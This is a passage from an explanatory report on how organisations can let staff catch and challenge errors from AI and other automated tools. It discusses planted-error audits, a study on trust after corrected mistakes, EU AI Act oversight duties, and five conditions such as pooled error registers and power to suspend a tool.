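An organisation could learn more by planting errors, as earlier studies did with doctors. It might put a wrong AI result into each of 40 practice files and give each file to a different employee. Suppose 24 employees notice the error, 15 of them mention it to someone, and six of those get the file stopped. Then 16 employees noticed nothing, nine noticed but kept quiet, and nine spoke up without effect. These groups need different remedies, and training in how to spot errors would help only the 16 who noticed nothing.

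### Whether correcting an error costs trust

A professional may also stay silent because she expects clients to think less of her if they see a correction. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that clients do. In the study, 157 people recruited online each played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the student selected an invalid course and the adviser at first failed to notice. The adviser then either found the problem in a rule book or asked an AI tool to check, or an AI tool monitoring the session flagged the problem automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

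People who had seen the adviser miss a problem rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and goodwill lower than people who had not, and said they were less likely to use the adviser again. Catching the error did not detectably increase trust in the AI. Whether the adviser worked alone, asked the AI for help or had the AI monitoring automatically made no reliable difference to the loss of trust. The loss tended to be smallest with automatic monitoring, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

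This doesn't show that advisers should hide their mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared corrected errors with no errors, and had no group in which an uncorrected error came to light later. Some loss of trust is also reasonable, since an adviser who misses an invalid course is probably less careful than one who doesn't. The AI in the experiment was always right, the stakes were low, and each participant saw only one session. A client who has worked with an accountant for ten years might react differently.

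But the study suggests why a professional might be tempted to hide an error. Suppose that admitting it would lower a client's trust in her by 10 points, while being caught hiding it would lower that trust by 50. If she cares only about the client's opinion, hiding the error seems better when the chance of being caught is below 20%. Her firm usually has more to lose, because an uncorrected error can harm the client and lead to a claim.

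A firm can change this calculation by checking work before the client sees it, when a correction does the professional less harm. It can also judge staff by the errors that reach clients, not by the number they report. Once an error has reached a client, the firm should be prepared to lose some trust. Trying to explain the error away can lose more, as Pinsent Masons found with its second letter.

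### What the EU requires of organisations that use AI

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment or to assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

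Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use.

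These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed their start from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have competence and authority, which resemble two of the three conditions for effective challenge at a bank, but it does not require the third, an incentive to find faults. A recruitment manager with a target for filling posts could legally oversee the tool that helps her meet it. The Act also does not define the "necessary" support overseers must receive, so a deployer could train an overseer well and then give her 300 decisions a day to review.

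The EU AI Act would probably not have helped Horizon's operators even if it had existed and applied in Britain, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. It also does not automatically treat a general office assistant like Copilot as high-risk. An organisation that waits for the law to require oversight may therefore fail to oversee the systems its staff use most.

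### Five conditions an organisation can provide

The Horizon and West Midlands cases suggest five conditions that would let staff question a tool, whether or not it uses AI. No study has tested all five together.

| Condition | What the organisation does | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Includes the check in workload targets | Staff still open the sources on busy days |
| Access to evidence | Provides source documents, logs and known faults | Someone disputing a result can see them without going to court |
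| A route past the line manager | Names a person outside the team who must answer concerns by a deadline | Some concerns have led to changes |
| Pooled error reports | Keeps one register for all teams, including complaints from outside | Someone with a problem can find out whether others have had it |
| Power to suspend | Names a person who can stop the tool and prepares a fallback | Staff have practised working without it |

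A caseworker who spends 15 minutes on each of 30 cases fills a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If her employer wants her to spend five more minutes checking the AI summary in each case, it has to reduce her target to 22 cases or accept that she will skip many of the checks. Telling her to "verify everything" without changing the target mainly ensures that she is blamed when a summary turns out to be wrong.

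An organisation can most easily secure access to evidence before buying the tool, when the supplier still wants the sale. The contract should entitle the organisation to logs for any disputed result and prompt notice of faults found at other customers. It should also let the organisation share this material with the person affected. Fujitsu's records of known bugs would have helped an operator far more than another call to the helpline.

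Staff need a way to raise concerns about a tool with someone other than their line manager, because a manager who chose the tool, or whose results depend on it, is a poor judge of complaints about it. NHS trusts have Freedom to Speak Up Guardians for concerns that staff can't raise with their managers, but Mondaq reports that many guardians lack enough protected time. The person who hears these concerns needs that time, the right to see the evidence, and access to the board if managers ignore her. Professional duties to speak up, like those of actuaries, and agreed phrases for raising a concern are much more useful when staff have such a person to go to.

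Offices that use the same tool should pool their error reports in a shared register. Suppose ten offices together normally report two errors a month, and one month they report seven. If the reports arrive independently, a month with seven or more would happen by chance only about once in 18 years, so someone should investigate. If each office keeps its own list, seven offices might each see one error and dismiss it. The register should record what the person was doing when the error occurred and which version of the tool they used, since details like these would have connected the operators whose screens froze. It should also record how many outputs staff checked, because a rise in reports may only mean that they checked more.

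People outside the organisation need to be able to add to the register. Horizon's operators were contractors, and the Maccabi supporters had no connection to the police. Someone outside the team that runs the tool should keep the register, and nobody should be able to delete an entry.

**Power to suspend.** Switching a tool off can also do harm. If the Post Office had switched off Horizon overnight, thousands of branches would have had no way to keep their accounts. It could instead have kept using the software while suspending debt collection and new prosecutions based on disputed shortfalls. A bank could similarly let a fraud detector flag accounts but have a person decide whether to freeze them.

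The organisation should decide in advance when it will suspend a tool, such as after two confirmed errors of the same kind that harmed someone. It should make stopping the tool easier than restarting it. For example, one named person could suspend it for a week, and restarting it sooner would require a written explanation of the fault from someone who doesn't depend on the tool's results.
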